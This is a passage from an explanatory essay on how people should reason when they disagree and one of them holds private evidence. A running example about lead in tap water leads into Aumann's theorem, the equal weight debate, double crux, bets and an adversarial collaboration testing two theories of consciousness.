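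The reason for a silence matters here too. In *Beckles v The United Kingdom* (2002), a man had answered only some of the questions at his police interview and said at his trial that he had been following legal advice. The European court faulted the judge for not directing the jury clearly enough about this explanation. A suspect may follow a lawyer's advice to say nothing whether or not he is guilty, much as Ana may keep her promise whether or not the water is safe.

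If Ana accused the landlord of hiding a bad test result and he refused to comment, she could not use his silence as her main evidence. A landlord with nothing to hide might also refuse if he expected the tenants to sue him. But if she produced a letter in which the laboratory told him the water was unsafe, the tenants could reasonably expect him to explain it, and they could give some weight to his silence if he didn't.

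## Agreeing without seeing the evidence

Ana can keep the report to herself and still tell Ben how sure she is. If she says 90 per cent and he says 20, each learns something about what the other knows. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people who know each other's credences must have the same credence, even if neither has shown the other any evidence.

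### Aumann's theorem

People usually state Aumann's agreement theorem with three conditions. Ana and Ben must have a common prior, meaning they would have the same credences if neither had private evidence. Each must update on new evidence as probability theory requires. Their present credences must also be common knowledge: Ana knows Ben's credence, he knows that she knows it, she knows that he knows that she knows it, and so on without end. If all three conditions hold, their credences are equal, and in Aumann's phrase they cannot "agree to disagree".

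Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall that when they first read the theorem in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. But the idea of the proof is short. Let F stand for everything that is common knowledge between Ana and Ben, and let *a* and *b* be their credences in the claim. F leaves open several things that Ana may have seen. Her credence must be *a* in each case, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge that it is *a*. Someone who has the common prior and knows only F must average over these cases, which gives a credence of *a*. The same reasoning about what Ben may have seen gives that person a credence of *b*. Since the person has only one credence in the claim, *a* = *b*.

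The proof holds whatever the evidence is, but it relies heavily on common knowledge, which two neighbours don't have when they start talking.

### Announcing credences in turn

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how two people could reach agreement. Ana announces her credence. Ben works out what evidence could have led her to that number, rules out everything else, updates his own credence and announces it. Ana then does the same with his number, and they continue until neither learns anything new from the other's number.

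Aumann had given a simple example in which two people know nothing about a coin and consider every possible chance of heads equally likely. Each privately sees one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. Once they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know that there was one head and one tail, so they return to 1/2 because of the evidence, not as a compromise.

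If there are only finitely many things the two might have seen, the process must end, since they can't go on ruling things out forever. When it ends, their credences are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal. Until then, an onlooker may see no progress. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number *n*, two people can repeat the same conflicting credences for *n* − 1 steps and then agree.

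A small example from *Rational Dialogues*, with the numbers scaled up, shows how people can learn from an announcement that sounds like a repetition. A table contains 80 equally likely situations, and the claim is true in 20 of them. Ana knows which row the actual situation is in, and Ben knows which column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | true in 9, false in 3 | none | false in 24 |
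| Row 2 | none | true in 3 | false in 9 |
| Row 3 | false in 24 | true in 8 | none |

In fact, Ana is in row 1 and Ben is in column 1. Ana says 1/4, because the claim is true in 9 of the 36 situations in her row. Ben learns nothing from this, since she would have said 1/4 in any row. He also says 1/4, because the claim is true in 9 of the 36 situations in his column. They now seem to agree, but both still have more to learn from each other's answers. Ben would have said 1 in column 2 and 0 in column 3, so Ana now knows that he is in column 1. That leaves her with 12 situations, and the claim is true in 9 of them, so she says 3/4. She would have said 0 in row 3, so Ben now knows that she is in row 1, and he says 3/4 too.

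In the same paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite record of two people's alternating credences could be the start of a rational exchange. One person may be an expert whose credence never changes, while the other's rises and falls before they agree. The only exception is a record in which one person announces a credence of 0 or 1 and the other does not agree at once. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis regard announcing certainty as equivalent to claiming a proof, so if the other person still disagrees, at least one of the two is not rational. A credence of 99.9999 per cent does not require the other person to agree at once.

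So a neighbour who heard Ana repeat "90 per cent" and Ben repeat "20 per cent" all evening could not show from their words alone that either was being unreasonable. This is a fairly weak defence of them, because the proof constructs a set of possibilities that would make the exchange rational but gives no reason to think Ana and Ben are in that situation rather than just being stubborn.

### Agreement on a worse answer

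Two people can also agree too early. Ana and Ben each roll a fair die where the other can't see it, and they ask how likely it is that the numbers match. Each puts the chance at 1/6 and would have done so after any roll, so they learn nothing by announcing it to each other. Their credences are equal and are common knowledge, so the procedure is over. Yet if Ana had said "I rolled a six", Ben would have known whether the numbers matched.

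Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare among all possible cases, because they depend on an exact coincidence. If both dice were slightly uneven, landing on the numbers from one to six with chances of 16.4, 16.5, 16.6, 16.7, 16.8 and 17.0 per cent, Ana's credence would be 17.0 per cent only if she had rolled a six, so announcing it would reveal her number. This helps ideal reasoners much more than it helps people. Two neighbours who rounded to the nearest five per cent would both say 15, whatever they had rolled, and would be no better off than with fair dice.

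Agreement can also hide how much two people know between them. Someone has a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time. They toss it twice. Ana and Ben each see one toss, picked separately at random, so they may or may not see the same one. Both see heads, so each is 90 per cent sure that the coin favours heads.

When Ana announces this, Ben learns that she saw heads too. If the coin favours heads, the chance that both of them see heads is 0.9 if they saw the same toss and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if they saw different ones, which averages 0.855. If it favours tails, the corresponding figures are 0.1 and 0.01, which average 0.055. The prior odds were even, so:

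odds that the coin favours heads = 0.855 ÷ 0.055 ≈ 15.5

That is a credence of about 94 per cent, and Ana reaches it too when Ben announces it. Both had said 90, so averaging their credences would have left them at 90. They could do better still by saying which toss they saw. If they saw the same one, they have only one observation and should go back to 90 per cent. If they saw different tosses, they should be almost 99 per cent sure.

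Likewise, if a second neighbour told Ben that she was also 90 per cent sure about the lead, he would need to ask whether she had read the same report as Ana or one from a different laboratory.

### Different starting points and doubts about the speaker

Ideal reasoners who start from different priors can move further apart when they hear the same news. The LessWrong post *Aumann’s Agreement Revisited* quotes an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. A Mr N goes on television to say that a common drug is unsafe. All three viewers agree that he would certainly say so if it were true, but they differ about how likely he would be to say it if the drug were safe:

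| Viewer | Credence beforehand that the drug is safe | Chance that Mr N would call a safe drug unsafe | Credence afterwards that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who trusts him | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| B, who thinks him erratic | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| C, who thinks him a rascal | 90% | 99% | 90% |

A and C agreed about the drug until Mr N spoke. They now disagree sharply, though neither has miscalculated. A reader of the post objected that this leaves the puzzle unsolved, since people's opinions of Mr N's honesty should converge as well. They might if A and C looked through his past claims together, but then A and C would be relying on evidence that both can see. If they only exchanged credences about his honesty, they would first need to agree about each other's reliability.

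Doubts about competence have a similar effect. In another example from the post, two people each consult a private device that reports a coin toss correctly 99 per cent of the time. Each is 80 per cent sure that the other is rational on this subject, and assumes that an irrational partner would insist on the opposite result whatever had happened. One has seen "heads" and hears the other announce 99 per cent confidence in tails. Out of every 10,000 such pairs, the listener should expect these cases to fit what he has seen of the toss and heard from his partner:

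- a rational partner whose device was wrong, about 79 (the coin landed heads)
- a rational partner whose device was right, about 79 (the coin landed tails)
- an irrational partner, 1,980 with the coin on heads and 20 with it on tails

His credence in tails therefore rises only from 1 to 4.6 per cent, while his credence that the partner is irrational jumps from 20 to about 93 per cent. If irrational partners were instead equally likely to insist on heads or tails, the figures would be less extreme, at 7.7 and 86 per cent. Even so, a moderate doubt about someone's judgment can remove nearly all the weight of what they say, especially when the listener thought it very unlikely. If Ben was already unsure whether Ana understands laboratory reports, hearing that she is 99 per cent certain may strengthen that doubt more than it changes his mind about the water.

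### Lederman's hidden assumptions

People who openly disagree are so common that some writers have drawn a conclusion from Aumann's theorem about priors. Since reasonable people do agree to disagree, they argue, reasonable people must start from different priors. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that this does not follow, because the proof uses four further assumptions that the usual statement leaves out. It must be common knowledge between the two people:

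1. which prior they share
2. that each of them updates on it correctly
3. that whenever one of them knows something, she knows that she knows it
4. that they update only on truths

In one of his examples, Evens and Odds consider a number from 1 to 6. Both at first think all six numbers are equally likely. The number is 1. Evens learns that it is 1 or 2, and Odds learns that it is 1, 2 or 3. Evens then thinks the probability that the number is even is 1/2, and Odds thinks it is 1/3.

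Normally they would soon agree. Odds would have said 2/3 if he had learned that the number was 4, 5 or 6, so Evens could infer from his 1/3 that it was 3 or less. If she then repeated 1/2, he could rule out 3, because she would have said 0 if it were 3, and he would say 1/2 too. In Lederman's version, however, Odds would have started with a different prior if the number had been 4, 5 or 6. On that prior, 5 was four times as likely as any other number, so he would still have said 1/3. Evens therefore learns nothing from his answer, and the two remain at 1/2 and 1/3, although they share a prior and each knows the other's credence. Odds knows that they share a prior, but he does not know whether Evens knows it. As far as he can tell, the number might be 3, in which case she could not rule out 4.

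Lederman constructs similar cases for the other assumptions. It is common knowledge between Leo and Ulrich that they have the same prior, but not which one it is. Diotima updates correctly but would have updated badly if she had learned something else. Clarisse judges the size of a distant rectangle by eye, without knowing exactly how much she can tell about it. In each case two people's differing credences are common knowledge, and neither has reasoned badly from what they actually learned.

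He admits that some of these examples feel artificial, but the uncertainty behind them is ordinary. Ben can't learn anything precise from Ana's 90 per cent unless he knows what she would have said if the report had been vaguer, or about a different tap. Some people become 90 per cent confident after reading a rumour, and others only after two independent tests.

He can get part of the way by asking how sure she was before she read it. If she has gone from 10 per cent to 90 per cent, her odds have moved from 1:9 to 9:1, so she is treating the report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81. That ratio is more useful to Ben than her credence alone, because he could apply it to his own starting odds even if they differed from hers. He is unlikely to accept the full 81 for a document he has never seen, but he can ask what in the report is so convincing, and she might be able to answer without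 showing it to him. He should treat what she says about its strength as a more detailed version of her original assertion.

### How far to defer to someone who knows more

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking how much weight to give another person's judgment. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, begins with people to whom one defers completely. If a weather forecaster has all your information and more, and you trust her judgment, you should adopt her credence. Elga calls such a person an expert. But you may also know something she doesn't. Perhaps you have been secretly seeding the clouds. Then her forecast of a 5 per cent chance of rain is not the right figure for you, and you should ask what she would say if she knew about the clouds. Elga calls someone you treat in this way a guru:

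- expert: your credence in rain = her credence in rain
- guru: your credence in rain = her credence in rain, given your extra information

If Ben has a letter in which the water company reports a clean test, Ana is closer to a guru than to an expert. Even if he trusted her completely, he should not copy her 90 per cent. He should tell her about the letter and ask what she thinks now. If she says that her report is more recent and that the company tested a different street, he has a much better reason to move towards her view than before.

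Elga adds that nobody deserves complete deference in practice. If a forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude she was crazy. The harder question is how to treat an epistemic peer, his term for someone you expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree.

### The equal weight view

Elga and the philosopher David Christensen think you should give a peer's judgment the same weight as your own. Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither has had more wine than usual. Christensen thinks both should consider the two answers about equally likely.

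In Elga's main argument, you and a friend judge a series of close horse races. If you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed, then after many disagreements you could become very confident that you were the better judge. You would have reached this conclusion without learning the result of any race, just by assuming that your friend had made most of the mistakes. Elga finds that absurd, even if you are the better judge.

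The equal weight view sometimes allows you to favour your own answer instead of meeting in the middle. In Elga's version, your credence that you are right should match how likely you would have thought it, before considering the question, that you would be right in a disagreement under these circumstances. If you know your friend can't think straight in hot weather and it is a hot day, you can favour your own answer. You can also favour it if your friend says each person owes $280 for a modest dinner, as long as you would have expected in advance that an answer you found insane would usually be wrong.

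Ben should apply this version because, unlike the two friends at the restaurant, he and Ana have different evidence. They may be equally good at judging evidence, but she has read a report that he has not. He should ask himself what he would have expected, before anyone mentioned lead, if they disagreed and Ana had read a laboratory report but would not let him see it. He would probably have expected her to be right more often than himself because of the report, but less often than if she had been willing to show it. He has no particular reason to settle on the midpoint between her 90 per cent and his 20. He was trying to answer the same question in his earlier calculation from her assertion and her refusal.

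On the same view, though, Ben's doubt gives Ana no reason to change her mind. In Christensen's example, he vividly remembers having bacon and eggs for breakfast, but a friend thinks he may have had cereal. He need not change his mind, because the obvious explanation for her opinion is that she wasn't there. Ben's doubt has a similar explanation, since he has not read the report and would doubt Ana whether or not it was sound. If he read it carefully and was still unconvinced, she would have a reason to think again. By keeping the report private, she also misses the chance for him to notice a mistake.

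### Kelly's objection

Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view gives too little importance to the original evidence. Two peers study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2. One arrives at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that the first should lower their credence a lot and that the second may have to move a little. But he denies that they should move equally far, because they still have the original evidence, and it favours 0.2.

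He supports the point with an example of two peers who both misread their evidence. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. When they share their credences and average them, they reach 0.8. If the equal weight view made this credence reasonable, two people who had both misjudged the evidence could arrive at a rational belief just by averaging their mistaken ones.

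Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, is that people should respond to all their evidence, including both the original evidence and how others have judged it. Other people's opinions can still matter a great deal. He imagines a mathematician who has correctly proved a theorem and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently declares it unsound. She should become less confident, even though her proof is correct.

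Elga could reply that the person who read the evidence correctly cannot know this just because her reading seems right to her, since her peer's reading also seems right to him. This is a strong reply if the question is what rule she could knowingly follow. It is a weaker answer to Kelly's objection that two people who have both misread a document do not become reasonable by averaging their conclusions.

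The disagreement between Elga and Kelly matters little to Ben as long as he has not seen the report. Kelly says that a third person who knows only that two equally well-informed people have credences of 0.2 and 0.8 may reasonably settle on 0.5, since their opinions are all this person has to go on. Suppose the plumber who showed Ana the report thought it supported 20 per cent, and she thought it supported 80. If Ben knew nothing else, both views would let him choose 50. The views differ about Ana and the plumber, who have read the report. Elga would say they should give each other's judgments equal weight if they regard each other as peers, whereas Kelly's answer would depend on what is in the report.

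Kelly also compares other people's beliefs to litmus paper. Litmus paper that turns red is evidence of acid because it is a reliable sign of acid, and a forecaster's prediction of rain is evidence for the same reason if rain follows 80 per cent of such predictions. Ben could estimate Ana's reliability by recalling other times when she was very sure of something he could later check. That would help him more than knowing how sincere she is, since a sincere person may still be wrong about half the things she is sure of.

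### Evidence that there is evidence

Richard Feldman, another defender of equal weight, argued that it makes little difference whether the evidence is private. Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, quote a 2007 passage in which he considered a theist and an atheist who each have an insight they cannot share. Each knows about the other's insight, so neither can stick to his own belief just because one of the insights is his. Feldman's reason was that "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P". If this is right, Ben already has some evidence about the water, because he has some evidence that there is a report.

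The principle has exceptions, although it is plausible and people rely on it whenever they believe a newspaper account of a medical study. Fitelson (2011) gives a simple counterexample in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*. Someone draws a card from an ordinary pack, and John knows what it is. You learn only that it is black. This makes it more likely that John knows the card is the ace of spades, which would give him conclusive evidence that it is an ace. Yet the card is no more likely to be an ace than before, since 2 of the 26 black cards are aces, the same proportion as in the whole pack.

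His other example is a man named Joe with a full head of white hair. The white hair suggests that Joe is over 35, and men over 35 are somewhat more likely to be bald. But nobody should take Joe's full head of hair as a sign that he is bald.

Similarly, suppose Ben discovers that the landlord has just replaced every pipe in the building. That makes it more likely that there was a report of high lead levels, which would support Ana's claim. But new pipes also make it less likely that the water is over the limit today. Ben would have found evidence that a report supporting the claim exists, yet his discovery would, on balance, count against the claim.

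Tal and Comesaña try to find a version of the principle that counterexamples don't refute. They point out that evidence for a particular fact, such as that the card is the ace of spades, need not be evidence that conclusive evidence for an ace exists. In Fitelson's example it isn't, because the chance that John has seen an ace stays at 1 in 13. The philosopher William Roche altered the story so that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black then doubles the chance that John has conclusive evidence of an ace, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but doesn't make an ace more likely. Tal and Comesaña answer that it matters whether such evidence exists, not whether John has it.

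Tal and Comesaña themselves give exceptions even to that version. If you learn that there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but also that it did not rain, the evidence gives you no reason to believe it rained. They therefore propose to exclude cases in which the same information also defeats the evidence it points to. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, rejects two earlier attempts to refute this repair and offers a counterexample of his own. The exact principle remains in dispute, but Ben can learn from the exceptions to look for a further fact, such as the new pipes, that makes the report more likely to exist and the claim less likely to be true.

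Tal and Comesaña make another point that bears more directly on how much Ben should believe. Evidence for a claim is often easy to find, even when the claim is false. If John has seen that the card is the seven of clubs, he also knows that it is either an ace or the seven of clubs. Four of those five cards are aces, so this fact alone would make an ace 80 per cent likely. It is misleading, and John has better evidence, since he has seen the card. But someone told only that John has evidence for an ace learns almost nothing, because John would have some such evidence whatever the card was. Ben learns more from Ana's statement that there is a report, because not every building has a laboratory report of too much lead. He still needs to know roughly what kind of report it is, and whether she has seen any evidence to the contrary.

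## Finding evidence that both sides can see

Ana and Ben can leave the report alone and test the water themselves. The report only mattered as evidence about the water, which they can still sample from their taps. If they test it together, Ana can keep her promise and Ben doesn't have to take anyone's word.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

They should first fix the wording of the claim, because two people can agree on a phrase and mean very different things by it. Sabien's *Double Crux* retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked for the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he discovered that some meant a 20 per cent chance and others 80. "Over the limit" could cause similar trouble. Lead dissolves into water standing in a pipe, so the first glass of the morning may contain much more lead than one from a running tap. If the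 legal limit where they live is 10 micrograms per litre, they might settle on the claim that water left overnight in the pipes to their two kitchen taps contains more than 10 micrograms of lead per litre.

Each of them should then predict the result. If Ana's report gives a figure of 24, she can predict a result between 18 and 30. If the test finds 22, Ben will learn something about the report as well as the water, because someone who had invented the report would probably not have guessed so well. If Ana thinks giving a range would break her promise, she can just say she expects a result well over 10.

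Next they should agree on what will count. A result of 10.5 could be a small measurement error, so they might decide to repeat the test for anything between 8 and 12. They should also agree on who fills the bottle, which laboratory analyses the water, and how many tests they will do. The number of tests matters because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a kit wrongly reports too much lead in 5 per cent of safe samples. If the water was safe but Ana could keep ordering kits until one supported her claim, she would have about a 23 per cent chance of a false alarm within five tests.

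They can also work out beforehand how far each result should move them. Suppose the kit reports too much lead in 90 per cent of samples that are over the limit, and in 5 per cent of samples that are not. A bad result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, and a clean one has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1/9.5. If Ana starts at 90 per cent and Ben at 20, their credences change as follows:

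| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 90% | 20% |
| After a bad result | 99% | 82% |
| After a clean result | 49% | 3% |
| After a second clean result | 9% | 0.3% |

A bad result would bring Ana and Ben close to agreement. A clean one would leave them 46 points apart, which is reasonable because Ana has read a report that Ben hasn't. The last row holds only if whatever might have spoiled the first sample would not spoil the second, so the second should be collected by someone who didn't collect the first.

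Ana's current credence of 90 per cent must equal the average of the credences she forecasts for each result, weighted by how likely she thinks that result is. So she can't say that a bad result would make her surer and a clean one would make no difference.

Then they look at the result. Ben may still object to it, but he should ask himself whether he could have made the same objection before he saw it. If he says only after a bad result that the bottle might have been dirty, Ana can point out that he rinsed it himself.

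Ben can pay for the kit without taking over Ana's burden of proof. A clean result would not prove that she made anything up, because the water may have improved since the laboratory sampled it.

### Double crux

Sometimes people can't tell what they should test. Suppose the kit shows too much lead, and Ana now wants the tenants to pay for new pipes throughout the building, but Ben is against it. No laboratory can test whether they should replace the pipes.

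Sabien's chapter in the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique for such cases called double crux. A crux for Ben is a proposition that would change his view of the pipes if he changed his mind about it. A double crux is a proposition the two people disagree about that is a crux for both of them. They first make the disagreement as specific as they can, preferably in terms of actions, and then look for a double crux. When they find one, they each imagine learning the answer, to check that it would change their minds. They repeat this until they reach something they can investigate.

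Ben first says that new pipes cost too much. "If they were free," Ana asks, "would you want them?" He thinks about it and says no, because the workmen would be opening up the walls for nothing. Cost was a reason, but not his crux. She asks why it would be for nothing. "Because I think the lead comes from the pipe under the street," he says, "and that would still be there." Ana had assumed that it came from the old pipes in the walls. Ben asks whether she would still want new ones if he was right about the street. "No, I'd want the water company to dig up the road." He admits that he will vote for the new pipes if she is right about the walls.

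Their double crux is now whether the water picks up its lead inside the walls. They could compare a sample from the point where the water enters the building with one from a kitchen tap. But when Ben imagines reading in a letter that the water is clean at the entrance and bad at the tap, he still isn't convinced. The tap itself might contain lead, and replacing a few taps would be much cheaper. Ana hadn't thought of that and agrees that finding the lead there would change her mind too. They decide to take a third sample after running the tap just long enough to reach the water that stood in the wall.

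Nobody has tested anything yet, but the two now agree that the tenants should replace the pipes if the lead comes from the walls and leave them alone if it doesn't. Sabien counts this conditional agreement as success, even if they never resolve the original question. In ordinary arguments, by contrast, he says people hide their cruxes. Someone who wants to win might bury the one reason that matters in a list of eleven, hoping the other side will waste its time on the rest.

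The technique works less well when someone has many modest reasons and none is decisive. The participants can also spend too long examining their own beliefs. A reader of Sabien's chapter described people looking for a double crux in a dispute much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, although none of them knew any medicine. They searched what they already knew for testable beliefs, when they would have done better to open a textbook. Ana and Ben might likewise save time by asking a plumber.

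There is little evidence that double crux works better than any other patient conversation. An earlier CFAR post introduced it as an informal method rather than a finished one. Sabien calls the approach tentative, reports "some preliminary success", and says the technique "has yet to receive formal study". People who sign up for a workshop on changing their minds may be unusually willing to do so, which could explain some of that success. The handbook cites psychological research suggesting that people are more open to unwelcome information when they see being objective as a success, but this supports the attitude it recommends, not the steps themselves.

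### Bets

A bet requires much of the same work, because both sides have to agree on the wording, a deadline and someone to judge the result. They can't bet that "the water is bad", because neither would know when to pay. Bets also make it costly to exaggerate. Suppose that before the first test, Ben offers to sell Ana a ticket that pays £10 if the water is over the limit. The ticket is worth £9 to Ana, who is 90 per cent sure that it is, and £2 to Ben, who puts the chance at 20 per cent. If she buys it for £5.50, each of them expects to gain £3.50, though only one of them can gain. If she won't pay more than £3, Ben may suspect that she was never 90 per cent sure.

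The best-known bet of this kind began in 1980. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had warned that a growing population would run short of resources, while the economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would make them cheaper. Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. By 1990 the world had about 800 million more people, but all five metals had become cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

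Simon won partly by luck. A recession soon after 1980 reduced the demand for metals, and a cartel that had held up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. Suppose prices had a 70 per cent chance of falling over any ten years if Simon was right about resources, and a 50 per cent chance if Ehrlich was. The fall would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, and someone who started undecided should have ended up 58 per cent confident that Simon was right. Five metals also provide much less evidence than five separate bets, because one recession can affect all of them.

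People refuse to bet for many reasons besides doubt, though a refusal is often taken as an admission of it. Someone may dislike gambling or be unable to afford a loss. Ben may hesitate because Ana has read a report that he hasn't, and the more eager she is to bet, the more he ought to hesitate. Ana may refuse because taking a neighbour's money using a document he can't see feels like cheating. A person may also think the bet is about the wrong thing. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including rising temperatures. Simon declined because his claims were about human welfare, and he did not think the trends measured it. Unless Ben knows that Ana normally likes to bet, he would learn very little about the water from her refusal.

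Bets on large theories are harder to judge. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years neuroscientists would work out how consciousness arises in the brain. Koch conceded in June 2023. Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* reports that the two men settled the bet using the inconclusive results of a large experiment that supporters of rival theories had helped to design.

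### Adversarial collaboration

The experiment was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design and run a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea because he was tired of what he called "angry science", in which scientists publish attacks on each other and then trade replies. He and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a common mistake in judging probabilities, and in 2001 they published an adversarial collaboration on it with Barbara Mellers, who acted as arbiter.

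Their paper advises others in a dispute to look for results that would change both sides' minds at least a little, and to say in advance how they would interpret results they did not expect. The arbiter should write this down so that nobody can misremember it later. Both sides should also accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and agree that each may propose another, since people who dislike a result quickly think of something the study should have done differently. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted their own results differently at the end.

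Kahneman later advised the researchers who tested the theories of consciousness. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), he thought such projects could be worthwhile even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because other people might.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

Planning for the experiment began in 2018. According to the New York Times reporter Carl Zimmer (2025), researchers usually devise a theory, collect evidence for it and argue that it is better than the others. Lucia Melloni, one of the experiment's leaders, told him that scientists "are not incentivized to kill our own ideas". She and her colleagues formed the Cogitate Consortium and brought together the leading supporters of two theories.

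Global neuronal workspace theory, associated with Stanislas Dehaene, holds that a person becomes conscious of something when a network of brain areas broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself. Its supporters, including Koch, think the relevant network is probably towards the back of the brain.

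The researchers could not test these central ideas directly, so they tested what each side expected to happen in the brain. Dehaene, Koch and Tononi all co-wrote the published plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The plan fixed the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Teams with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data.

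*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like symbols. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, left or right. Participants had to spot a few particular pictures, such as one specific face. In each block of trials, half of the pictures were irrelevant to this task, which helped the researchers separate seeing a picture from doing something about it. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

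| What the researchers examined | Integrated information theory predicts | Workspace theory predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about a picture | Mostly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex as well | The back held the kind of picture and its orientation. The prefrontal cortex held the kind, with almost no sign of orientation |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active. The prefrontal cortex responded when the picture appeared but not when it disappeared |
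| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas further back, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory. A measure added later supported workspace theory but found no lasting synchrony at the back |

The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing response when a picture disappeared. At that moment the participants became conscious of a blank screen, so the theory implies the workspace should have updated. None of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern, although many responded when the same pictures appeared. The same analysis found the pattern at ten sites elsewhere in the brain, so the method could detect it.

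For integrated information theory, the main failure was that the researchers did not find the predicted synchrony at the back of the brain. This is weaker evidence, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for the prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The theory did pass the test of lasting activity, but the criteria were lenient, since evidence about any one feature of a picture was enough to avoid failing. The researchers found no lasting record of orientation, even though participants could see it the whole time.

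Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results fitted their view that areas at the back of the brain are enough for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony to the small number of electrodes or the wrong range of frequencies. A reply on behalf of the other side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argues that the study confirmed several key predictions, including a brief response in the expected period after a picture appears. It adds that every picture was clearly visible, so the researchers could not test the theory's most central claims, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

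That does limit what the study could show. But Dehaene had accepted the design before anyone saw the data, and a theory about how people become conscious of things should also cover the moment when a picture gives way to a blank screen. Both sides could still reasonably keep their theories, because a wrong prediction about where or when the brain does something need not refute the idea behind it. Ana would be in a similar position to Dehaene if the kit found nothing in the kitchen taps and she pointed out that her report was about the bathrooms. She could be right, but Ben could fairly ask why she had agreed to test the kitchens.

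The project also caused a public quarrel. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and judged that it did not meaningfully test the theories. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who had no part in the study, told Zimmer that the best one could hope for from such a collaboration was that "other people may change their minds", but Lau did not think even this had happened.

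Another difficulty is that the two theories share some predictions with other theories. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, point out that a test of a shared prediction can count against several theories without showing which is better. To choose between two theories, researchers need a measurement for which the theories predict opposite results. Ana and Ben could not settle their dispute by testing the colour of the water, since both expect it to be clear.

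Ferrante and colleagues also found no agreed way to combine so many results into one verdict. Another collaboration has tried to solve this problem in advance. Its paper, *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, registers each side's predictions and specifies a Bayesian method for comparing the theories. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the original two theories in monkeys and mice, whose brain activity they can record in more detail.

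### Looking for cruxes about the risk from AI

The researchers in the consciousness study could run an experiment, but people who disagree about the distant future have to look for earlier events that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

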